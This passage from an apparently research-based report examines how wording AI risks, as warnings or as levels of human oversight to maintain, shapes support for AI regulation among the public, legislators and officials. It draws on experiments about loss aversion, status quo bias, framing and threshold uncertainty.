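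| Statement | Politicians should intervene (control group: 64%) | Willing to sign one of the petitions (control group: 45%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to say that someone should act, but it did much less to make them agree on what to do. Participants could choose as many policies as they liked from a list of nine. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, and by similar amounts. The one clear difference was that readers of the pessimistic statement were more likely than readers of the optimistic one to want a tax on robots.

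The pessimistic statement also did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Tiredness may have hidden some of its effect, because people who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing and the control group did not. But even among the three groups that read a statement, willingness was only about three points higher in the group that read the pessimistic one. Willingness also overstated commitment, since about 43% of all participants said they would sign and only around 3% did.

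When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups.

In these results, as in those of Sahn and colleagues, the text made less difference as questions moved from whether there was a problem towards a particular remedy. The results are not evidence against describing risks as levels to maintain, because no politician in the experiment promised to keep employment above some minimum. The pessimistic statement also included a promise to act, which may partly explain its effect on the demand for intervention.

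### Opinions that have not settled

Greater alarm sometimes leads to support for policy. In *The As-If Machine*, co-writing a personal story made two risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but changed attitudes far more on satellite security than on science funding.

At the start of the science story, the participant needed a medical specialist, and the first appointment was 14 months away because the government had cut grants for training specialists. The satellite story described an ordinary day during a cyberattack, when services such as card payments and navigation might stop working. In both experiments, one comparison group read an expert's text on the topic and another co-wrote a story about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

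Some of the experiments' questions were about government spending. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had co-written the satellite story gave cybersecurity grants to state and local governments an average priority of 74, while both comparison groups gave them 62. In the science experiment, people who had co-written the story wanted 19.4% of federal spending to go to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Readers of the expert's text wanted 17.2%, and writers of unrelated stories wanted 16.8%.

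The researchers think opinions on science funding were harder to move because they were more settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites over the previous two years. Political ideology also explained more of the variation in attitudes toward science funding (3.9%, compared with 0.7% for satellites). Within the science experiment, the story changed the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject by 0.32 SDs compared with the expert's text, but had no effect on people who knew more.

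The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments used different questions. The science attitude score was based on only two questions, one of which was how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. A story about a future delay gives people little reason to change that answer. The satellite score had seven questions, all about the importance of the issue, spending on it or willingness to oppose cuts. The effect on attitudes toward science funding might have been larger with a better questionnaire.

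Making a risk personal can also draw attention away from policy. In the science experiment, about 13% of the critical comments analysed came from people who focused on their own predicament and lost sight of funding as a political question. A warning about AI that makes readers think about their own jobs could have the same drawback.

It is hard to say whether opinions on AI regulation are more like those on satellites or those on science funding. AI is constantly in the news, and 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about it by early 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. That suggests opinions are settling. But party loyalty affects them less than it affects opinions on many other issues. When the center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight areas of policy better than Donald Trump, the gap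 between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation. It was still 65 points, though a question that names two politicians is bound to bring out party loyalty.

In a seven-country study in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government made a significant difference. Alarm and support for regulation therefore go together across individuals, but this doesn't show that one causes the other.

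### How much room is left

Alarm may add little support simply because most people already support AI regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. The 76% in the USC survey came from a different sample in October, so the two figures do not show a trend.

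This is sometimes called a ceiling effect. A person who has given the highest possible answer cannot go any higher, however alarming the text.

The Annenberg figures allow a rough estimate of how much greater alarm could raise support for regulation. Among people who expected AI's impact to be very negative, 83% said there was too little regulation, compared with 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm. Suppose a frightening message moved a tenth of the public from the second group to the first, a large shift for one message, and that these people adopted the views of their new group. The share of the public saying there was too little regulation would rise by 2.6 points, which is within the survey's margin of error.

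But several results suggest that the ceiling does not explain why alarm fails to become support. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28 across the seven countries and 5.40 in the United States, where the SD was 1.59. The US average was therefore 1.6 points, or about one SD, below the top of the scale. An effect of 0.16 SDs, the size of the effect on priority in the experiment by Sahn and colleagues, would raise it by about a quarter of a point. Some people will have answered 7 already, but the average still has room to rise that much.

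The experiments also suggest that support was not already too high to rise. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, the pessimistic statement added 6.7 points to a baseline of 64% in favour of intervention, almost exactly the share who wanted more regulation in the Annenberg survey. On the four American social problems, the priority that people gave to government action averaged between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 7, which left plenty of room for an increase, yet it still moved less than anger did. The University of Michigan researchers looked for a ceiling effect that might explain the weak result on science funding and found none.

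The ceiling matters more because of how pollsters measure support. When they ask only whether there is too much or too little regulation, someone whose support for more regulation grows from mild to strong gives the same answer both times. A threat description could therefore strengthen support without changing the poll result. General questions also don't require people to give anything up, and polls that make people choose between regulation and something else can produce quite different results.

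On some questions, wording has even less room to change the answers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten of the 2,140 adults polled in September 2026 said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. "Keeping AI under human control" is close to describing a level to maintain, though it gives no number. The result shows that people can care a great deal about maintaining a good condition, but not whether they care more than they would about "preventing AI from escaping human control", because the poll didn't test that wording.

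AI's rank among other issues has much more room to change. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) gives before-and-after figures, which most polls on voters' priorities lack. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose by six points to 66%, while the share who put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on tripled from 7% to 21%. Most of that increase came after August, when the share was 11%. It reached 16% in September and 21% in early October, which fits the timing of the AI break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

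AI was still far behind inflation and the cost of living, which stood at 61%. But it had risen more than any other issue in the poll that year, from a level so low that further increases are easy to imagine. Raising AI's priority among voters is probably more useful to an advocate than raising support for a policy, since politicians can safely ignore a measure that two thirds of voters favour if hardly any of them base their vote on it. It is less certain that wording can raise priority. The rise followed months of events, and when Sahn and colleagues changed only the wording, answers about priority moved least.

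## Does the word "maintain" change what counts as a loss?

Suppose a government publishes an index of human oversight of AI, from 0 to 100. The index is at 60, and forecasters expect it to fall to 50 unless the government pays for audits that would hold it at 60. A minister could ask parliament to "keep oversight at 60", or could promise that the audits will leave it "10 points above the forecast". Both descriptions are of the same programme, with the same cost and result, but according to prospect theory, parliament could give them very different weight.

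If listeners take 60 as their reference point, doing nothing is a ten-point loss, which the 1992 value function values at −17.1. If they take the forecast of 50, the programme is a ten-point gain, valued at 7.6. The same ten points therefore carry 2.25 times as much weight under the first request.

The minister could also choose a floor below today's level or a target above it. For each case, the table shows how much better the same programme looks than doing nothing.

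| Request | Reference point | Value with the programme | Value without it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Keep oversight at 60" | 60 | 0 | −17.1 | 17.1 |
| "Get oversight to 70, starting with this programme" | 70 | −17.1 | −31.4 | 14.3 |
| "Never let oversight fall below 55" | 55 | 4.1 | −9.3 | 13.4 |
| "10 points above the forecast" | 50 | 7.6 | 0 | 7.6 |

The programme looks best when the target is exactly today's level. With a floor of 55, the first five points of the decline only use up a surplus. With a target of 70, oversight is already below the target, and each further point of loss counts slightly less under the value function.

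The table has no threat description because "Oversight will fall from 60 to 50" has the same reference point as the first row. Loss aversion therefore gives no reason to expect "maintain" to do better or worse than a warning. It predicts that both will do better than a request worded as if the decline were a given.

### Why a survey need not find the same ratio

Listeners don't have to adopt the reference point a minister suggests. Zamir (2012) notes that people usually, though not always, take the status quo as their baseline. Someone who knows the index is at 60 may therefore see a fall to 50 as a loss, even if the minister talks only about beating the forecast. Expectations could matter too. *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?* (Heffetz and List, 2011) starts from a model by Kőszegi and Rabin in which the reference point depends on what people expect. A public that already expects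 AI to escape human control might see an index held at 60 as a pleasant surprise, whatever the minister calls it.

Even if the wording moves the reference point and makes the programme's value 2.25 times as high, the number of supporters may not rise by the same factor. Suppose people support the programme when its value to them is greater than its cost, measured in the same units. Someone who puts the cost at 5 will say yes to both requests, and someone who puts it at 20 will say no to both. Only people who put it between 7.6 and 17.1 will change their answer. Support will rise by their share of the public, which could be ten percentage points or almost nothing.

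Loss aversion may also be weaker in some settings than in others. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* lists conditions that encourage the choices loss aversion predicts, including high stakes and describing the safe option as the status quo. A survey about AI oversight has no stakes for the person answering it, although the word "keep" might make the safe option sound like the status quo.

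Sahn and colleagues found no effect of policy wording in their experiments, which is consistent with these doubts. But the experiments didn't test "maintain", because all the bills promised to improve on present conditions rather than just prevent a decline.

### Preferring what is already there

The word "maintain" can make a decline look like a loss, and it can also make an option attractive by presenting it as the current one. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tested the second effect on 486 students, mostly first-year business students, who answered a questionnaire in which they played managers, investors or officials. Some saw a list of new options, while others saw the same list with one option described as the existing arrangement. The researchers varied which option that was.

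One question was about how to divide a budget. The table shows how often students chose each split when they had only two options.

| Split | Described as the status quo | No status quo | Described as the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60–40 | 61% | 46% | 24% |
| 50–50 | 76% | 54% | 39% |

Each percentage comes from only 17 to 24 students, so none is precise, but most of the questions showed the same pattern. Pooling the answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if a share N of people chose an option in the neutral version, 0.17 + 0.83N would choose it when it was the status quo. Support for an option would rise from 50% to about 59%, or from 90% to about 92%. Unpopular options gain the most, and the bias is weaker when people have strong preferences.

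The main result has held up. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questions with two samples of just over 300 Americans each. It found strong support for the bias in three of them, including the budget question, but not in the fourth, which was about the colour of a car.

People can also become attached to their own earlier choice. In another part of the questionnaire, students chose a small or large airline fleet in each of two years, and could switch at no cost. When the forecast for the first year was bad, 43% chose the large fleet. When the forecast for the second year was bad, after a good one for the first, 57% chose the large fleet. The groups had only 23 and 28 students, but the result suggests a risk in setting levels to maintain. A government that adopts a floor of 60 for today's AI systems may keep it after more capable systems have made 60 too low.

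*Loss aversion and status quo label bias* (Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel, 2010) uses loss aversion to explain why a policy is more attractive when it is labeled as the status quo. Replacing an existing policy means losing its advantages and getting rid of its drawbacks, and people give the losses extra weight. Suppose a rule that people must review AI decisions has equally large advantages and drawbacks. The rule would look worth keeping if it were already in place, but it would look unattractive as a new proposal because its drawbacks would then be the losses.

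Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel found that policies became more attractive when labelled as the status quo, and that they could predict the size of the increase from how much people said they would dislike losing what the policy offered. If that carries over to AI, the phrase "maintain human review" should work best when people can name something good that human review does for them. For example, a patient whose doctor has overruled a computer's mistake is more likely to see human review as something to lose than someone who has never noticed a reviewer.

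### Two status quos in AI policy

For AI, "keep things as they are" can mean keeping today's level of human control over AI systems or keeping today's light regulation of them. If AI is weakening human control, a government cannot do both. Holding oversight at 60 would take new rules, because it would fall to 50 under the current ones.

Both sides can use the word "maintain". A supporter of the audit programme can ask parliament to maintain human control, and an opponent can ask it to maintain companies' freedom to develop AI. A listener who accepts both reference points faces a loss either way. The loss-aversion multiplier of 2.25 then applies to both losses and cancels out, so the listener's choice depends only on which loss is bigger.

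Light regulation is the stronger status quo, though. Samuelson and Zeckhauser define the status quo option as doing nothing or sticking with a current or previous decision. Light regulation continues if parliament does nothing, while present human control continues only if somebody acts. They also point out that in daily life people may not notice that they have a decision to make. Human oversight could decline through thousands of separate software purchases without any vote on whether it should. Describing oversight as a level to maintain, and publishing an index of it, might help because officials would see from a falling index that doing nothing is also a choice.

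Uncertainty may add to the advantage of existing law. Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, found status quo bias when the odds were clear for one option and unclear for the other, but not when both were clear or both unclear. Legislators know roughly what today's rules require but not what a new AI regulator would do, which is the kind of mismatch that produced the bias. But they may be just as unsure where today's rules will lead, and an advocate could weaken the bias by pointing this out.

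The bias would probably not be enough to defeat a popular measure. If 70% of people would choose new AI rules over light regulation when neither was in place, then by Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equation, making light regulation the status quo would cut that majority to about 58%. The calculation gives only a sense of scale, because it is based on classroom answers about budgets and car colours, which can't predict a vote on AI. The two researchers also expect the bias to be stronger outside the classroom, where people have habits and past commitments to defend.

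Once a country has AI rules, they are part of the legal status quo, which makes them easier to defend. Sahn and colleagues describe an experiment on pollution in which some people read that keeping an existing rule would produce job gains, and others read that dismantling it would produce job losses. An advocate of AI rules could use either argument only after winning a first law. "Maintain" is therefore a better word for defending rules than for introducing them, unless the advocate applies it to human control.

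### Paying to prevent a decline

If a loss of ten points weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain of ten points, people should be willing to pay more to prevent the loss than to get the gain, about 2.5 times as much under the 1992 value function. The ratio is slightly higher than 2.25 because each additional dollar counts for a little less than the one before.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked a similar question about rent. Students played the head of a consulting firm. In one version, the firm was in an old building, and students said how much more rent they would pay to move to a newer, better-located one. In the other, the firm was already in the newer building, and students said how large a rent cut they would need to move to the old one. The new landlord would pay the moving costs. On a common scale, students would pay 10.1% for the better building but demanded 22.4% to give it up, or 2.2 times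 as much.

That is close to 2.25, but it doesn't confirm the prediction for public spending. The second group said how much compensation they would accept, and that amount isn't limited by what they have, as a payment would be. A finance ministry needs to know what people would pay to stop oversight falling from 60 to 50, and what they would pay to raise it from 50 to 60. No valuation study appears to have asked the public both questions about AI, so the case for a "maintenance premium" in AI budgets rests on an analogy with office rents.

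People may not have a definite price for oversight. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact figure in mind. That person could pay $18 for it one day and refuse to pay $12 another day without making a mistake. If a taxpayer's value for ten points of oversight is just as imprecise, a survey's wording could change the taxpayer's answer without revealing what they "really" want to pay.

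Budgets also have their own status quo, which is last year's figure. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had students play a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and local farmers. They varied only how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought.

| Previous allocation to the town (acre-feet) | Average allocation students chose |
| --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 153,000 |
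| 200,000 | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 200,000 |

Raising the previous figure by 200,000 raised the average choice by 47,000, or about a quarter as much. All the students had the same information about what the town and the farmers needed, so the previous figure should not have affected their choices.

A constant level of oversight may require a growing budget. If AI systems make twice as many decisions next year, auditors will have to check twice as many to keep the same share under review. A minister who asks to "maintain oversight" is then asking for a large increase in spending, but a legislator who hears "maintain" may approve only last year's amount. To avoid this misunderstanding, the minister would have to say how much it costs to keep reviewing the same share, and that a flat budget would reduce it.

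### What listeners can infer from "maintain"

A listener who hears "keep oversight at 60" can also reasonably infer that the minister finds 60 acceptable, because a minister who thought it dangerously low would probably have asked to raise it. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, call this information leakage.

Bayes' rule shows how much a choice of words can reveal. Suppose a listener thinks the minister is equally likely to be satisfied or dissatisfied with 60, and expects a satisfied minister to say "keep" 80% of the time and a dissatisfied one to say it 30% of the time, perhaps because more is not achievable. Otherwise, either would say "raise". Hearing "keep" should then increase the probability that the minister is satisfied from 50% to 73%, and hearing "raise" should reduce it to 22%.

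Those percentages are invented, but Sher and McKenzie have shown that speakers do leak information when they choose between logically equivalent descriptions. In one experiment, people rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of those whose die had only one black side described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more times than their die gave them reason to expect.

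Listeners pick up on this. In another experiment, participants had a full cup of water and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and then set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to set down the one that had been full. Questionnaires afterwards showed that participants had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

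The same habits can affect budgets. Sher and McKenzie discuss an earlier study in which people gave a research team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. In their own follow-up, people describing an impressive team were more likely to mention its successes than people describing a terrible team with the same record. So it was sensible for readers to take the positive wording as a recommendation.

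For oversight, the same inference could reduce funding. A good record is a reason to give a research team more money, but to spend less on repairing a problem. People who read that "reviewers can reverse 92% of AI decisions" may conclude that the reviewers do a good job and deserve support, or that the problem is under control and the money should go elsewhere. Before putting such figures in a budget request, advocates of level descriptions would want to know which conclusion people draw.

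Careful reading doesn't protect against this kind of influence and may even increase it. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "girls are just as good as boys at math", which states that the groups are equal but implies that boys set the standard. In two experiments with 1,593 people, those better at spotting implied meanings were more likely to conclude that the group presented as the standard had more natural ability. However, some people noticed the sentence's influence and resisted it when it played on a stereotype.

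The effect of wording also depends on trust in the speaker. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 people in which the speaker's interests sometimes matched the listener's and sometimes competed with them. The framing effect was consistently smaller when their interests competed. So if an AI company says that oversight should stay at its present level, people who think the company wants to avoid new rules may learn little from the word "stay". The same words from an independent auditor could be much more reassuring.

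Many people see nothing wrong with responding to wording. McKenzie and colleagues asked whether a patient should be influenced by whether a doctor says that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Just over half thought being influenced would be in the patient's interest. Reading an argument against this view made no significant difference.

"Maintain" may therefore increase support for the audit programme by making inaction a loss, but also reduce it by implying that the present level is good enough, which makes action seem less urgent. No experiment has compared the sizes of these two effects for AI. A minister could try to remove the implication by saying "oversight is already too weak at 60, and we must not let it fall further", although this would make the request sound more like a warning.

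### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A level to maintain is most useful if people know that something bad happens below it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied how this knowledge affects cooperation. Groups played a game in which members could contribute money, and the whole group would suffer a catastrophe if the total fell short of a threshold.

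An invented example shows why the threshold matters. Ten countries can each spend up to 10 units on prevention. If they spend less than 50 in total, a disaster costs each country 15.

- *Known threshold.* If nine countries spend 5 each, the tenth can prevent its own loss of 15 by spending 5. Nobody has a reason to drop out, so the countries only need to trust one another to do their part. Game theorists call this a coordination game.
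- *Unknown threshold.* Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability. Each unit of spending lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That saves the country that pays only 0.15 on average, at a cost of 1, but it saves the ten countries 1.5 between them. All of them would be better off if everyone paid, yet each does better by leaving it to the others. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
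- *Nearly known threshold.* If the threshold is somewhere between 45 and 55, each unit spent within that range lowers the chance of disaster by ten points and saves the country that pays 1.5. Cooperation is worthwhile again.

In this example, cooperation can be worthwhile as long as the range is less than 15 units wide. Uncertainty about the size of the disaster undermines cooperation much less. If the disaster could make each country lose either 10 or 20 units with equal probability, the average loss would still be 15 and the calculation would not change.

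Real players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When Barrett and Dannenberg told groups the threshold, the vast majority contributed enough to reach it, even when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. When the threshold was uncertain, most groups contributed so little that catastrophe was inevitable. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then varied how wide the uncertainty was. Behaviour changed sharply around the dividing line the theory predicted, with groups cooperating below it and failing above it.

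Uncertainty about the threshold also affected whether players kept their word. In experiments of this type, groups with a known threshold contributed roughly what they had proposed and pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, groups pledged less than they had proposed and then contributed less than they had pledged.

Barrett is pessimistic about what this means for the climate. According to Climate Central, an organisation that reports on climate science, he thinks countries will have an incentive to do too little unless scientists reduce the uncertainty to almost nothing, which he believes they can never do. The 2014 experiment is slightly more encouraging, since it suggests that the uncertainty only needs to be small enough.

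The uncertainty is very large for human oversight of AI. Nobody knows whether serious danger begins when the index falls to 55 or to 20, whether the danger rises gradually, as with most planetary boundaries, or whether the index measures the right thing. "Keep oversight at 60" therefore doesn't give rival companies or countries the known danger point that made cooperation work in the games. Each could reason that 58 is probably safe too, especially if more checking would let a competitor get ahead. Threat descriptions have the same weakness, because a warning that AI could escape human control rarely includes the point at which this would happen.

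Stating a threshold with more confidence than the evidence allows might produce cooperation for a while, but that cooperation would probably collapse if the index fell below the line and nothing happened. It would be more honest to set a threshold by law. If companies must pay a large fine whenever people can reverse fewer than 90% of their systems' important decisions, they know exactly where their own losses begin, even if nobody knows where the danger to society begins. The exact figure could be arbitrary, like a speed limit, as long as a regulator could measure compliance and collect the fine. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments are not evidence that such a law would work, because their players faced a catastrophe rather than a penalty.

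## Do legislators and officials respond as the public does?

Most of the experiments so far tested members of the public or students, but legislators write the laws on AI, and officials draft the budgets. They have staff and experience, and they answer to voters, so they may respond differently. An advocate could want their attention, their stated support for a policy, or money. Researchers have tested how different messages about AI affect legislators' attention. They have also asked officials which AI policies they support, but without varying the description of the risk. The experiments on officials' decisions about money are not about AI.

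### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, two political scientists working with a non-partisan AI think tank emailed all of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators. Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe the experiment in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. Each legislator received one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet. Some focused on AI's economic and geopolitical implications and others on its social and ethical ones. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

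The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, and whether they clicked to register for a webinar or attended it. Stories increased engagement by 30% compared with the control email, and neutral information increased it by about as much. Economic and ethical emails were equally engaging, regardless of the legislator's party.

The 30% increase is relative, so if 5% of the control group had clicked, it would raise the rate to 6.5%. It may also overstate the effect of stories, because the control group was offered a page about an unfamiliar think tank, which gives a busy legislator little reason to click. The comparison between stories and facts is fairer, and it showed no advantage for either.

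Legislators with opposing views may click the same link, so a click doesn't show what they think of a policy. One may want to regulate facial recognition, another may want to block regulation, and a third may click in case a reporter asks about it. Sometimes an aide may have clicked instead. Attending a webinar doesn't commit a legislator to a vote either.

The emails also did not compare threats with levels. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as especially prominent in American AI policy. An advocate could express any of them as a threat or as a level. For example, "China will overtake us in AI" is a threat, while "America should keep at least half of the world's AI computing power" is a level. Changing the topic of the emails made no difference to engagement, which counts slightly against the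 idea that the harm named matters most. But none of the reported topics was jobs or children, the themes that did best with the public.

### The disease problem in three parliaments

The disease problem provides better evidence on choices. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave it to citizens and serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, gave a similar problem to staff of the World Bank and of the Department for International Development (DfID), which then ran Britain's foreign aid. The figures for politicians and citizens are estimates from the first study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

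| Group | People | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians | 154 | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| Citizens | 1,557 | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| World Bank and DfID staff | 2,591 | 22% | 65% | 43 points |

Wording had a similar effect on all three groups. The effect was slightly larger for politicians than for citizens, but with only 154 politicians, that difference could easily be due to chance.

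The two wordings in the World Bank and DfID version were not strictly equivalent. The problem described a disease expected to infect, rather than kill, 12,000 people, so readers of the "saved" wording could assume that some of those not saved would recover. Banuri and colleagues argue that this misreading would have made the gamble more attractive in the "saved" version, in which case the true gap would be larger.

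These results show that public office does not make people immune to wording, at least in choices between a sure result and a gamble.

A wider comparison also suggests that elites and the public respond similarly, though a later reanalysis weakens this evidence. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected studies that ran the same experiment on ordinary citizens and on elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The effects clearly differed between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, removed unsuitable comparisons, combined similar ones, and found clear differences in 21 of the resulting 90.

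They also noticed that only 28 of the treatments had a clear effect on the public and only 30 on elites. If neither group reacts to a message, their reactions will look alike, but we can't infer from this how they would react to a message that does affect them. In 19 of the 30 cases with a clear effect on elites, the public reacted differently. That probably overstates the gap, because the cases where elites reacted most include some where chance exaggerated their reaction.

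The comparisons most relevant to framing are those about well-known psychological biases. When Guntermann and Lenz excluded these, they found 20 clear differences between elites and the public in the remaining 66 comparisons. By subtraction, only one of the 24 excluded comparisons showed a clear difference. So elites may differ from the public in many ways, but not much in their susceptibility to familiar biases.

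### What expertise protects against

*In a league of their own* reports that some researchers expect politicians to decide differently from other people because they have more experience and expertise, while others stress the similarities. If expertise makes officials less susceptible to framing, advocates have less reason to worry about wording when they write for a ministry than for the public.

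Banuri and colleagues found that the wording gap remained after they controlled for whether staff worked on health or had a degree in economics or development. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because staff were randomly assigned to a wording. Both groups should have contained similar shares of experts, so controlling for expertise could hardly have changed the gap. A better test of whether expertise matters would compare the gap among health specialists with the gap among everyone else.

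They also tested whether discussion reduces the effect of wording. At an annual retreat, 81 DfID economists answered alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. When answering alone, those who read the "die" wording were 17% more likely to choose the gamble, and discussion did not reduce the difference. But both members of each pair had read the same wording, so neither could tell the other about the alternative. Officials discussing AI in a ministry may have read different wordings, such as a warning about AI and a report on how well oversight is working.

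Level descriptions rely on officials reading figures correctly, which another of their experiments tested. Staff saw a small table of results and had to say which conclusion it supported. Everyone saw the same numbers, but some were told they came from a skin cream trial and others that they came from a study of minimum wages. In the skin cream group 65% answered correctly, compared with 45% in the minimum wage group. Staff who favoured more equal incomes did worse when the figures showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor, and those who favoured larger income differences did worse when the figures showed that it helped.

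People with economics degrees were more accurate overall, but the subject of the table affected their answers about as much as it affected other people's. Opponents of regulation might misread an index of human oversight in the same way, finding reasons to deny that a drop from 92% to 85% is a real decline. Discussion may help, because the table has a right answer that one colleague can show another. When the DfID economists worked in pairs, their accuracy improved by 12%, although some of that gain may have come from seeing the question a second time.

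Many officials also lack expertise in AI itself. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across both surveys, 52% did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 30% did. In Britain, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that only 23% of members of parliament felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. If readers take wording as a hint about what is normal, an official who doesn't know how much oversight is normal has as much reason to rely on that hint as a voter does, though officials have had time to learn since these surveys.

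### Accountability and the status quo

Officials also have to defend their decisions, which might make them think harder and be less influenced by wording. But accountability could strengthen status-quo bias, because an official who expects blame for a change that goes wrong may prefer to leave things alone.

Sheffer and colleagues tested for status quo bias by asking 377 politicians and 4,375 citizens to choose between two economic plans. One had 3% growth and a 3% deficit, and the other had 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers varied which plan they presented as the status quo. If the label had no effect, half the participants would choose the status quo on average, however popular each plan was. Instead, 67% of politicians and 64% of citizens chose it.

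Among politicians, 69% chose the 3% plan when it was the status quo and 34% when it was the alternative. Among citizens, the figures were 68% and 40%.

According to the study's abstract, politicians adhere more to the status quo than citizens do. The overall figures hardly support this, because the difference is three percentage points and could be due to chance. Most of the difference comes from Canada, where 76% of the 74 politicians chose the status quo, compared with 60% of citizens. Two thirds of the politicians were from Belgium, and they chose it one percentage point less often than Belgian citizens did.

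Some participants read a version that made them feel more accountable. In a related task, for example, this version said that the election was a month away and reporters were asking how they would vote. Among politicians, 65% chose the status quo when accountability was high and 70% when it was low. The difference may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that accountability makes politicians more attached to the status quo.

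There is little sign that accountability protects against framing either. In the disease problem, 54% of politicians took the gamble when accountability was high and 60% when it was low, again not a clear difference. But those figures measure overall willingness to gamble, not whether accountability narrowed the gap between the two wordings. The experiment also used an imaginary reporter, who is much less frightening than a real one, so real accountability could have effects that the experiment missed.

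More relevant evidence comes from studies of Italian public managers. *Prospect Theory Goes Public* (Bellé, Belardinelli and Cantarelli, 2018) reports five experiments in which the way an outcome was framed influenced policy and management decisions. Belardinelli, Bellé and colleagues found in experiments that framing was more likely to bias municipal executives when they used performance figures to judge the past than when they used them to plan. *Systematic deviations from rational decision-making in public administration* (Belardinelli, 2020) reports that asking managers to justify their choices did not remove the bias from judgments about the past.

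This matters because a government would use levels both to set requirements and to judge past results. It might require that people be able to reverse at least 90% of AI decisions next year, and later ask whether last year's 91% was good enough. If the Italian results carry over, whether a report gives the 91% of decisions that people could reverse or the 9% that they could not would affect an official's judgment of that result more than the choice of a floor.

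### What officials say about AI

The surveys by Hatz and colleagues took place before and after the release of ChatGPT.

| View among local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who say government should regulate AI | 75% | 84% |
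| Republicans who say government should regulate AI | 43% | 68% |

Pessimism rose by 20 points and support for regulation by 18, but in most of the experiments on the public, a message changed alarm much more than it changed support. Perhaps a year of news and personal experience persuades people in a way that one text cannot. But the surveys can't separate the effect of greater alarm from the effects of other changes, including what other politicians were saying.

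Officials' answers also depended on the policy. Across the two surveys, 80% thought stricter data privacy rules would be beneficial, 72% thought so of rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, and only 24% thought so of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Officials may expect AI to destroy jobs but still oppose a particular remedy.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) found that state legislators were more divided by party over AI policy than over AI's risks. In its survey of 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022, similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) were concerned about AI's social and ethical risks, but 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Only about 2% of the invited legislators took part, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but Sahn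 and colleagues found a similar pattern among the public. A description that alarms legislators of both parties may therefore leave them as divided as before on what to do.

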